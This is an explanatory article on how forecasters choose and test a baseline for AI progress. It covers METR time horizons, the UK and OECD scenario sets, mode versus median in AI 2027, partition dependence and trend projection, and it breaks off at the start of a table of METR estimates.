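# How forecasters choose a baseline for AI progress and test it against later evidence

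## What it means to call one course of AI progress the baseline

In forecasting, a baseline is the course of events that people treat as the default, describing other courses as departures from it. A finance ministry estimating the effect of a new tax on the budget starts from a projection without the tax. A statistics office usually publishes a central population projection along with a higher and a lower one. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) work in much the same way when they estimate how capable AI systems will be in two, five or ten years, and when, if ever, those systems will match people across most kinds of work, a level called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Most of their answers start from a picture of what happens if nothing unusual intervenes. Writers on AI use "the baseline" for several different pictures, and the differences matter when someone checks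 a forecast or acts on it.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It calls this length the system's *time horizon* and measures it by how long the task would take a skilled person. At the 50% rate, a system with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, gives METR's figures for software engineering as roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. It adds that the measure covers one kind of task at partial reliability and does not imply the same autonomy in other work. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, also acknowledges that the measure has flaws, but in early 2026 it still considered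 the measure the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

A *trajectory* is a course that AI progress could take over time, described by one or more such quantities. The description doesn't include how likely that course is. For example, one trajectory is 12 hours now, 24 hours in four months and 48 hours in eight months, and another is 12 hours now and still 12 hours in 2030.

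A *scenario* is a written account of one possible future, covering who builds the systems, who uses them, and how governments react. Many scenarios can share a trajectory. For example, a horizon of 48 hours could coincide with an economic boom in one scenario and a trade war in another. Convergence Analysis, a research group working on AI strategy, defines scenarios more formally as combinations of parameters set to particular values, often with a narrative attached.

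A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen that is specific enough to score against later events, such as "there is a 70% chance that the time horizon passes 100 hours before the end of 2027". A scenario becomes a forecast only when its author commits to it or gives it a probability.

A *baseline* is the trajectory that someone has chosen as the default. A reader can't tell from a trajectory's shape whether it is the baseline.

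### Four things that people call the baseline

Forecasters often use "baseline" to mean that the present trend continues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, largely assumes that the current trajectory of investment, scaling (building models with more computing power and data) and improvement will persist, though at varying rates. To turn that assumption into a forecast, forecasters must also choose a quantity and a rule for how it continues. For example, the two figures above, 4 minutes and 12 hours, 23 months apart, can be continued in several ways. If the level stays the same, the horizon in February 2027 is still 12 hours. If the horizon keeps gaining the same number of hours each month, it reaches about 18 hours. If it keeps multiplying at the same rate, it reaches about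 180 hours.

Other writers use "baseline" to mean the most probable path, which statisticians call the mode. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, comes close to this use. In the scenario, AI systems approach full automation of coding early in 2027 and outdo the best humans at every cognitive task about a year later. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026) that the team tried to write down what it thought most likely on the big questions. He said nearly everyone on the team saw 2027 as the most likely year for the transition, or close to it.

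The median of a probability distribution is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 47% thinly over later years and "never". The mode, or most likely year, is 2027, but the median is 2030, because that is when the cumulative probability passes 50%. Distributions over arrival dates tend to have this shape because the date can't be in the past but could be many decades away, and this long tail makes the median later than the mode.

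The gap between mode and median appeared while *AI 2027* was being written. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the median of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had slipped from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* points out that newspapers later compared the old mode with new medians and so overstated the change in the forecasts. By the dates listed there, and treating a year given without a month as the middle of that year, as the project does, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from mid-2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. That is a change of about two and a half years, but it looks like nearly three and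 a half when measured from the 2027 mode.

The same article also identifies another number that readers easily mistake for a median. Forecasters can run a model once with each of its many uncertain inputs set to its median value, or thousands of times with inputs drawn at random. The date from the single run sometimes differs significantly from the median date from the many runs. A website chart may well show the single run because it makes a cleaner line.

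Organisations use "baseline" in a more practical sense, for whatever their staff have agreed to start from. The Government Office for Science hopes that its five scenarios, which range from a slowdown to a take-off, will serve as a "shared baseline" for thinking across the British government. It treated estimating their likelihood as outside the scope of the work. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, also uses "baseline" for a range of plausible trajectories, from a plateau at about today's level to systems that broadly surpass human abilities, and attaches no probabilities to them. Sharing a set of trajectories helps with coordination, because a health department and a tax office that test their plans against the same futures can compare results.

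Nobody claimed that a planning baseline of this kind would come true, so it cannot be wrong in the way a forecast can. The British scenarios also leave out any policy intervention by the UK government, so that officials can test policies against them. If ministers then act and the scenario does not happen, the exercise may have worked as intended.

### The likeliest path can still be improbable

"Most likely" means more likely than each of the alternatives, though it can easily be misread as "more likely than not". Suppose a forecaster gives a 15% chance that the time horizon in February 2027 will be under 24 hours, 25% that it will be 24–72 hours, 40% that it will be 72–200 hours and 20% that it will be longer. Her most likely outcome is 72–200 hours, but she still gives a 60% chance that the horizon will fall outside that range.

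The figure drops further when there are more alternatives. *AI 2027* had to specify what goals its AI systems would end up with, and in its story they value, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any purpose. Lifland recalled giving that guess a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He and his coauthors chose it because they thought any other specific guess was even less likely.

Time horizon is a continuous quantity, so the chance that it equals exactly 96 hours is zero. A forecaster has to set a range around a path before she can give it a probability above zero, and the probability of the same central path depends on how wide that range is. Suppose she expects three doublings in a year, from 12 hours to 96, and her uncertainty about the number of doublings follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. She should then give about a 12% chance to a result within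 10% of 96 hours, and about 68% to a result within a factor of two, between 48 and 192 hours. Requiring the horizon to stay within the range at every quarter would lower both probabilities, since each added date is another chance to miss.

Stories have a similar problem with events. Lifland gave the example of a very strange event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. An author who writes down the most likely outcome for each month will always leave it out. Yet if the months are independent, the chance that it doesn't happen in 24 months is 0.97^24, or about 48%. With four more kinds of surprise, equally rare and independent of one another, the chance of two years without any surprise falls below 3%, although "no surprise" is still the best guess for each single month. The expected number of surprises over the period is between three and four. Lifland concluded that a path built from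 the most likely steps is too normal, and that his team had probably included too few strange events. He also recognized that including more lets critics call any particular one far-fetched, and that they will usually be right about that one.

### Two senses of "predictable"

When people defend a baseline by calling it predictable, they may mean either that the outcome is highly probable or that past forecasts of the same quantity, made by the same method, had small errors.

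A claim can meet the first standard and have little to do with the second. The Government Office for Science lists among its key findings that AI capabilities will continue to increase. Few people would dispute this, largely because it is vague, and it does not help forecasters choose between a horizon of 18 hours and one of 180.

A trend can also predict accurately for years without giving forecasters good reason to keep extending it. Hobbs and colleagues project growth in the computing power used for reasoning training, in which developers train a model to work through problems step by step. It could grow at its current rate for a limited time, but would probably slow by 2026 as it approached the total computing power available for training. A forecaster who had extended the trend until then would have made only tiny errors, but would have had little reason to extend it further.

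A good track record supports a high probability only while whatever produced the record is still in place. Hardly any record exists for the largest questions, and Sarma and colleagues point out that experts necessarily lack one on predicting AGI. The record on smaller questions is mixed. Convergence Analysis cites an analysis in which forecasts from a 2019 tournament on AI progress only narrowly beat chance.

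### What forecasters measure

The time horizon is one of half a dozen quantities that recur in this literature.

- Benchmark scores measure the share of a fixed set of test tasks that an AI system gets right.
- Time horizon measures how long a task can be, in skilled-human working time, before the system's success rate falls to the stated level.
- The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, measures a model's general ability as a single score combined from many benchmarks.
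- Training compute measures the total amount of computation that goes into developing a model.
- Revenue measures what customers pay for AI products.
- Expert dates record when specialists expect a milestone such as AGI, commonly as the year by which they give it a 50% chance; current answers run from the next few years to the next century, depending on whom one asks and how one defines the milestone.

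These do not all track the same thing. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. Benchmarks, the time horizon and the Epoch index help show whether a capability exists. Revenue is closer to a measure of deployment. Training compute is an input, and expert dates are opinions about when any of the three stages will come. As noted in the RAND report, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right, so they can hold different baselines without disagreeing.

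The quantity being forecast also limits what it can mean for a trend to continue. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, the best models went from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024. At that pace, the score would have passed 100% within another year and a half. Gains therefore had to slow because the test has a maximum score, whether or not AI progress slowed.

Using a forecast of one quantity to predict another requires a model with its own assumptions. The AI Futures Project wanted to forecast the arrival of the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original version of its model used time horizons to set how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) such a system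 would need. Two forecasters could accept the same trend in time horizon and still get different dates if they disagreed about the horizon at which coding counts as automated.

### Why the choice matters

Calling one course of AI progress the baseline usually means that only people who predict something else have to give a reason. If the baseline is continued growth, a person who predicts a slowdown has to name the cause, such as a chip shortage or investors losing confidence. If the baseline is decades without AGI, a person who predicts AGI sooner has to explain why. Convergence Analysis describes three scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek: AGI in about five years, AGI in about twenty, and "business as usual". The name "business as usual" makes the third look like the default before anyone has said how probable it is.

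The RAND report is an example of how unequal the treatment can be. It acknowledges that AI has been through "winters", periods when research advances stalled, and lists conditions that could bring another: a technical plateau, bottlenecks in computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation. It calls these plausible but says it does not develop the scenario in detail. That is a reasonable limit for a study of AGI forecasts, but readers who mistake its baseline for a finding will have seen very little of the case against it.

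Plans also tend to follow the baseline, but there is a good argument for keeping the planning assumption separate from the most probable path, because some futures would do more damage than others. If one future has a 50% chance and would cause an unprepared government one unit of loss, and another has a 15% chance and would cause ten, the less likely future accounts for three times as much expected loss. Sarma and colleagues draw a comparison with defence, where planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan or an attack on the scale of 9/11 even when they consider it unlikely, and warn against anchoring plans on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures". This calculation leaves out the cost of preparing and how much preparation would help, so it isn't enough on its own to decide which future to plan for first.

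A baseline is also hard to change once people have built on it. The *AI 2027* team could adjust the scenario's figures for computing power late in the work without much trouble. But Lifland told AXRP that shifting the whole story by a year or two would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the team made few changes of that kind. A government whose departments had each written plans based on a shared baseline would have much more to rewrite than five authors with one document.

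## Dividing the possible futures and naming one of them the baseline

Forecasters usually sort the possible futures into a few classes and then choose one class, or one path within a class, as the baseline, or default. How they sort the futures can determine which one comes out as the most likely, even when nobody's beliefs about AI change. Two official exercises from 2026 sorted the futures and chose a baseline in different ways.

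### The OECD's four classes

Hobbs and colleagues wrote their February 2026 working paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises its mostly wealthy members on economic policy. They sort the possible paths of AI progress up to 2030 into four classes: progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates. They drew on published research, interviews and information available up to October 2025. They describe each class in prose and with two sets of numbers.

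One set of scenarios uses a scale from 1 to 5 for nine AI abilities, such as language, problem solving and physical manipulation, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each ability. If progress stalls, those scores stay the same. If it slows, four of them rise by one level. If it continues, six of the nine reach level 4. If it accelerates, every ability reaches level 5 except the two that involve robots, which reach level 4.

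The other set projects METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate. For software engineering, Hobbs and colleagues started from a horizon of 137 minutes, which had been doubling about every seven months, and gave each class its own rule for projecting it forward. They also paired each class with an earlier technology that had followed a similar course.

| Class | Rule for the time horizon | Software engineering, mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
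|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computer chips' power |
| Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

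Each day here is 24 hours long, since a month is counted as 43,830 minutes. A 24-day task would therefore take someone working 40 hours a week more than three months.

A single class also covers very different speeds of progress. The rules were applied to seven kinds of task, whose observed doubling times ranged from 2.5 months for science questions to 20 months for self-driving cars. If progress "continues" for all seven, an AI system in mid-2030 can handle 24-day software projects, but a car can drive itself for only about a day before a person has to step in.

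The OECD team calls the 10% acceleration that sets the boundary of its top class "relatively arbitrary" and reports results for other values. If each doubling came 30% faster, the world that the "accelerates" class describes would arrive in 2027, and at 3% it would arrive in 2034. With no acceleration, it could still arrive by 2037. The classes therefore differ partly in when a given level of ability arrives, so a forecaster who moved the target date from 2030 to 2037 would have to redraw them.

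In the bottom class, software engineering plateaus at 4 hours, yet the Government Office for Science gives METR's figure for February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out, as 12 hours. Even considerable measurement error would not close that gap. AI progress could still stall before 2030, and Hobbs and colleagues mention a path that rises quickly until 2027 and then flattens, but the plateau would now have to be higher than the one they drew. Anyone who assigns a probability to "stalls" therefore needs to specify whether they mean a plateau at 4 hours or at some other level.

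### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

In 2023, the Government Office for Science, with advice from more than 70 experts, started by picking five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries deal with each other over it. It gave each one an axis with two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which makes 2^5, or 32, combinations.

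They then checked each outcome against all the others and discarded inconsistent combinations. For example, a world where hardly anyone can afford AI but nearly everyone depends on it might fail this test. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

Voters were asked to choose a diverse set of futures, not the most probable ones. If two of the 13 had been both very probable and very similar, a voter would have had good reason to drop one of them. The five winners are therefore not necessarily the five most probable.

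In the June 2026 update, the office kept the same broad approach but rewrote the scenarios. It separated the effect on jobs from the spread of AI use, which brought the number of uncertainties to six, and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. Combining two extremes of each uncertainty would give 64 scenarios, but the office kept the number at five. AI progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and speeds up sharply in Take-Off.

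Some revisions changed the number of scenarios for each speed of progress. The office lowered the capability score of "AI Wild West", the predecessor of Open Frontier, from 3 to 1 so that the scenario would represent a slowdown. It also merged two scenarios about dangerous advanced AI into Take-Off and used the free place for Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. These are sensible editorial reasons, but they have little to do with how probable a slowdown or a take-off is.

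The British set has no scenario equivalent to the OECD's "stalls". Even its lowest capability score describes systems substantially more capable than today's. The 2023 set included a scenario called "AI Disappoints", which the office replaced with "Slow Burn" because it thought AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively.

### Sets without probabilities

Neither team says how likely its futures are. The Government Office for Science argued that collecting data or calculating probabilities can't resolve some kinds of uncertainty. The OECD team thought the uncertainty too great to assign likelihoods, and concluded that the evidence couldn't rule out any of the four classes. Leaving out likelihoods also has a practical advantage, because many officials will stop reading the other scenarios once they see "45%" next to one.

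The OECD still made some judgements of likelihood. In weighing the case against a stall, it wrote that some useful new algorithms were likely by 2030 and that more computing power was likely to bring at least small gains. It also asked nine specialists in computer science and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, what they expected of AI in 2030. Their answers matched the "slows" and "continues" classes, but all nine considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some could imagine human-level or even superhuman systems by 2030, and some could imagine a halt.

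Those answers are the closest the paper comes to a baseline in the sense of a most probable path, but they are weak evidence for one. The panel had only nine experts, they had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace, and the paper reports no numbers. The answers also don't establish which of the two middle classes should be the default, and by mid-2030 those classes differ by a factor of twelve in the software tasks that AI can complete.

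Both teams nevertheless call their sets of futures baselines. A set has no default future, so each user has to choose one or plan for several.

In a case study in the Government Office for Science's report, the UK's Department of Health and Social Care took high AI capability as its baseline and used only three of the five scenarios (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off). It reasoned that the question for health and care is how the system will use and govern advanced AI, however likely it is to arrive. This is a reasonable way to find out where hospitals would come under the most strain. But it leaves out both slow scenarios, so the department no longer tests its plans against the same futures as a ministry that uses all five.

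### How the choice of classes shifts the probabilities

A reader with no other information may treat every scenario on a list as equally likely. Using the OECD's list, the reader would assign a 50% chance to progress stalling or slowing, 25% to it continuing and 25% to it accelerating. Using the British list, the reader would assign 40% to a slowdown, 40% to continuation and 20% to a take-off. The estimates for continuation differ by 15 percentage points because the British list has more entries for it.

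People who do have other information show a milder form of the same habit, called *partition dependence*, in which the probability they give an event depends on how someone has divided up the alternatives. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, 2005) reported five studies in which participants' answers leaned towards an equal split across whatever categories the researchers had listed. Fox and Clemen argue that people start from the equal split and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis, who elicit such probabilities professionally, showed it too.

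A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose a person's stated probability is a weighted average of the equal split and her real belief:

stated probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × belief

Here n is the number of classes and w is the weight given to the equal split. Suppose a forecaster believes AI progress has a 10% chance of accelerating, and w is 0.4. If she is asked to divide 100% among the OECD's four classes, she gives acceleration 16%. If she is asked only whether progress will accelerate or not, she gives it 26%. Surveys that ask experts to divide 100% among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios can be biased in the same way.

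People also tend to underestimate the probability of outcomes that are missing from a list. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. Some participants saw a version with several major causes removed. They should have added the probability of those causes to the branch for "all other problems", but they added far too little. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake as students. By analogy, an official who works only from the British scenarios may well underestimate the chance of a plateau, because nothing in them reminds her of it.

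The choice of classes can also change the baseline when a forecaster's probabilities are perfectly consistent. Suppose a forecaster gives these chances for the time horizon in mid-2030:

- under 100 hours: 30%
- 100 to 400 hours: 25%
- 400 to 1,600 hours: 20%
- over 1,600 hours: 25%

If he combines the two middle ranges and calls them "progress continues", that class has a 45% chance and becomes his baseline. If he keeps them apart, the most likely class is the one under 100 hours, and his baseline becomes a slowdown, even though his beliefs are the same. An author can make almost any future the most probable one by defining it broadly and splitting up the alternatives.

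Forecasters can guard against this by asking for the probability that a quantity will pass a given level by a given date, such as 400 hours by mid-2030, which doesn't depend on how many other classes there are. They can also ask the question using two different sets of classes and have people reconcile their answers. Either method needs classes that cover every outcome and don't overlap, and neither official set meets that standard. The OECD team says its classes aren't exhaustive, and the British office expects the real future to mix its scenarios or move from one to another. For example, if AI advances quickly until 2028 and then stops, its level in 2030 may fit "continues" while its rate of progress that year fits "stalls".

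### Mode, median and mean

The long tail that puts the median arrival date later than the mode pulls the mean later still.

Take an invented forecast in which the waiting time until AGI follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal bell curve. Let the median, m, be 6 years and let σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, be 0.9. Then:

- mode = m × e^(−σ²) = 6 × e^(−0.81) ≈ 2.7 years
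- median = m = 6 years
- mean = m × e^(σ²/2) = 6 × e^(0.405) ≈ 9 years

Counting from October 2026, the forecast's most likely date for AGI (the mode) is in mid-2029, the median is October 2032 and the mean is October 2035. A reader could correctly report any of the three as the baseline. The forecast gives an 18% chance that AGI arrives by the mode, 50% by the median and 67% by the mean. The chance that it arrives in the most likely twelve-month period is only about 11%.

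More uncertainty moves the mode, median and mean further apart. If σ rises to 1.2 and the median stays at 6 years, the mode falls to 1.4 years and the mean rises to 12.3. So a forecaster who becomes less certain but keeps the same median will have an earlier "most likely" date, and someone who follows only that date will think she has become more confident that AGI is close.

The mode also depends on how she measures time. If she counts in calendar years, the peak is at 2.7 years. If she uses ranges that each last twice as long as the one before, 3 to 6 years and 6 to 12 years tie for the highest probability, at 28% each, while 1.5 to 3 years gets only 16%. This is another example of partition dependence, but here it results from arithmetic alone. The median is six years on either scale.

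The mean waiting time is infinite if there is any chance that AGI never arrives. The median is less sensitive, and adding a 5% chance of "never" to the example moves it only from 6 years to about 6.4.

Which of the three to use depends on how bad errors of different sizes would be. The median minimizes the average size of the error. The mean minimizes the average squared error, so it suits a planner for whom a ten-year error is far more than twice as bad as a five-year one. The mode gives the best chance of being almost exactly right, which planners rarely need, though it is a natural choice for someone who has to set a story in a particular year.

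### What detail costs

Every detail an author adds to a scenario is another way for it to be wrong. Suppose a scenario contains ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Even with only four such details, the chance is about 41%.

Details in a good story are seldom independent. If one company pulls ahead in AI, governments become more likely to take an interest in it and rivals become more likely to try to steal its work. Suppose a story has ten details, where the first has an 80% chance and each later one has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has about a 50% chance. Authors can therefore limit how much added detail lowers a story's probability by choosing details that follow from one another, but the whole story can never be more likely than its least likely detail.

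Readers tend to judge a more detailed story more likely, because detail makes it easier to picture. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters at a conference in 1982 and described the result the next year in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher estimate, even though its scenario included the first group's event.

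A scenario can get most of its details right even if it is almost certain to get at least one wrong. In the independent example, the expected number of correct details is eight out of ten, and the chance that at least eight are correct is 68%. It therefore makes more sense to check a scenario detail by detail than to ask whether all of it came true.

### How *AI 2027* related to its authors' forecasts

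*AI 2027* involved both problems, because the team had to pick one date from a wide distribution and chose to write in great detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that 2027 was about Kokotajlo's median when work on the project began in early 2024, more than a year before publication. Kokotajlo's median then moved later, and by publication 2027 was roughly the mode for the whole team.

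Lifland's own median was later. He had earlier favoured the mid-2030s for AI that is broadly better than people, but after working on the team's numerical forecast he put his median at about 2031. He could help write a story set in 2027 without contradicting himself, because his mode could fall years before his median. A reader who took the year in the title as every author's median would have placed Lifland's about four years too early.

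The scenario's timing didn't come from the published model either. Lifland told AXRP that the team finished much of its forecast of computing power early and copied the results into the scenario. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding and how fast progress would go after that came later. They influenced the spacing of some milestones, but he described them as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. Finding an error in that model therefore weakens the argument for 2027 but doesn't show where the date came from.

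The team knew that adding detail would make the story less probable. Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true but specific ones are more useful, and that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. He gave several reasons for including the detail anyway. Few people had tried to write out the whole course of events. A concrete account gives critics something to disagree with and build on, and helps people who agree with it decide what to work on. A story also reaches more readers than an abstract argument and feels more real to them.

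These are good reasons to write a detailed scenario, but none of them makes the scenario more likely. The last one relies on the effect that misled Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters. Lifland estimated a 10% or 20% chance for the goals he and his coauthors gave their AI systems, so the whole story can't be more likely than that. The team also wrote two endings, one in which companies and governments race on and one in which they slow down. It considered the race more likely, but worried that a single ending would make the race look more certain than it was.

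The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour role-playing exercise that starts from April 2027 in the group's published story, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen it. The organisers chose that moment because it is the last one that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". They have run the exercise more than 30 times. Most runs end with superintelligence, but in some governments stay passive, in some China invades Taiwan, and in a few there is a world war. The published story is therefore best read as something like a baseline only until April 2027, and after that as one run among many.

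### Baselines that assume no policy response

Many baselines also include an assumption about what governments will do. The British scenarios assume that the UK government does not intervene, but other governments do act in them. In Augmented Growth, allied countries agree on safety standards, and in Take-Off, American companies join a partnership with their government that controls access to the best systems. The OECD paper instead lists deliberate or accidental government action among the possible causes of every class, from a stall to an acceleration. A British official can therefore use a British scenario to examine what a new law would change, while an OECD class may already include such a law.

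The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses a stronger condition, giving dates that assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. To turn a conditional forecast like this into an ordinary one, a reader has to estimate the chance that development goes that fast and the chance of AGI by the same date if it goes slower. Suppose a forecast gives AGI a 50% chance by 2031 at full speed. If she puts her two estimates at 60% and 20%, her overall probability is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20%, or 38%, so quoting the 50% without its condition would overstate her forecast by 12 points.

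People can forget the assumptions behind a scenario, as happened in climate science. Around 2011, researchers published four standard pathways for greenhouse gases up to 2100. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it implies by the end of the century. It assumes no climate policy, a large population, slow technological improvement and heavy use of coal, which put it near the top of the no-policy scenarios then available. In the following years, many scientists and journalists called it "business as usual".

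The climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in a January 2020 *Nature* comment, *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*. They argued that RCP8.5 required coal use to rise about fivefold by 2100, more than some estimates of how much coal could ever be extracted. The pathway led to almost 5°C of warming, whereas they expected about 3°C from the policies already in place. They thought researchers could keep using it to study extreme risks if they labelled it an unlikely worst case.

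Later that year, Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the pathway in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They calculated that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of it, and that of the four pathways it also best matched the emissions expected up to mid-century under existing and announced policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match relied on land-use emissions, which are much harder to measure than fossil fuel emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were falling below the pathway. Schwalm and his coauthors stood by their result. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, reported that experts considered emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 unlikely, though it didn't rule out greenhouse gas concentrations that high.

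The two sides were partly measuring different things. A pathway can match total emissions for 15 years and still depend on an implausible amount of coal 80 years later, so the good fit to 2020 only weakly supports using RCP8.5 as the default for 2100. The label also conflated two claims, that a future contains no new climate policy and that it is the future to expect. The pathways had no assigned probabilities, which might have kept those claims separate. The British and OECD scenarios for AI have no probabilities either, and a department that plans around Take-Off or Slow Burn could just as easily come to treat it as the expected future.

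## Projecting a measured trend forward

The most common way to build a baseline is to take the logarithms of a quantity's past values, fit a straight line to them and extend the line. The OECD's "continues" class, in which the doubling time never changes, is an example. Logarithms turn repeated multiplication into repeated addition. With base-2 logarithms, a quantity that grows from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 becomes 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the slope of the line is the number of doublings per year. A slope of 2 means a doubling time of six months.

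Forecasters can project a measured trend forward without a theory of why the quantity grows. But they have to decide how much past data to fit, and a forecast is of little use unless they also say how large an error to expect.

### The random walk with drift

Real data never lie exactly on a line. In an ordinary regression, forecasters treat the deviations as temporary. They assume a bad year has no effect on later years, so the forecast continues along the fitted line even when the latest value is off it. In a *random walk with drift*, each step adds the average growth plus a random shock, and each shock permanently shifts later values, so the forecast starts from the latest value.

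Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the random walk on the past costs of many technologies. If y is the logarithm of the cost, the model is:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + shock

Here μ is the drift, or average change per step, and the shocks have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The forecast for τ steps ahead is the latest value plus the estimated drift times τ:

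forecast = y(t) + μ̂ × τ

The estimate μ̂ is the average of the last m changes. The values in the middle cancel, leaving (y(t) − y(t − m)) / m, so only the first and last values in the window affect the forecast.

The variance of the forecast error, which is its average squared size, is:

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks. Each one adds σ² to the variance, and no amount of past data can remove it. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. An average of m changes has a variance of σ²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies that variance by τ². The two terms are equal when τ = m, so when a forecast extends further ahead than the length of the data, error in the drift adds more variance than future shocks do.

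For example, a 20-year forecast based on five years of data has a typical error of √(20 + 80)σ, or 10σ. With 16 years of data, the typical error falls to 6.7σ. With unlimited past data, it would still be 4.5σ.

### How the formula did on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond gathered cost data for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement. For each possible past date, they fitted the model to the five yearly changes before it and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to check.

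The errors grew with distance roughly as τ + τ²/m predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size, even after correcting for having to estimate σ from only five changes. Chance could not explain the gap. Allowing for it means widening the predicted typical error by about 40%.

Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to *autocorrelation*, meaning that a year of unusually fast improvement tends to be followed by another. They added a parameter for the strength of this effect, and a value of 0.63 matched the errors well at almost every distance. But they chose 0.63 because it matched, and a weighted average of direct estimates from the individual technologies was only 0.25, so the explanation for the errors is less well established than their size.

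Forecast errors shrank as the window grew from 4 changes to 16, the longest in the main comparison. This is what one would expect if each technology's average rate of improvement stayed about the same. Over long periods, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, though up to 11 years ahead the difference could easily have been luck.

Farmer and Lafond also used the method on solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year over 33 years of data. They expected the fall to continue. Unlike a trend line alone, the method also let them estimate the chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, which they put at 5%.

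Some forecasters predict costs from cumulative production instead of time, an approach known as Wright's law. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared the two approaches and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so when a forecast based on time was far off, one based on production usually was too.

This record is the best available evidence for trend projection, but it probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies using their full histories, including the years the forecasts were supposed to predict. They dropped 13 others, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster working in real time can't exclude the trends that are about to fail, because they don't yet know which ones those are.

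AI is also improving unusually fast. Of the 53 technologies, DNA sequencing improved fastest, with the natural log of its cost falling by an average of 0.84 a year. The natural log of METR's time horizon has grown by at least 1.3 a year, whichever period one fits. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks, so a forecaster should expect AI trends to be more erratic than those for plastics.

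### Applying the method to METR's time horizon

METR tests AI models on more than a hundred diverse software tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR runs each model about eight times on each task. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the time a skilled person needs for the task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

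In January 2026, METR (2026) published revised estimates, which include these:

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 |
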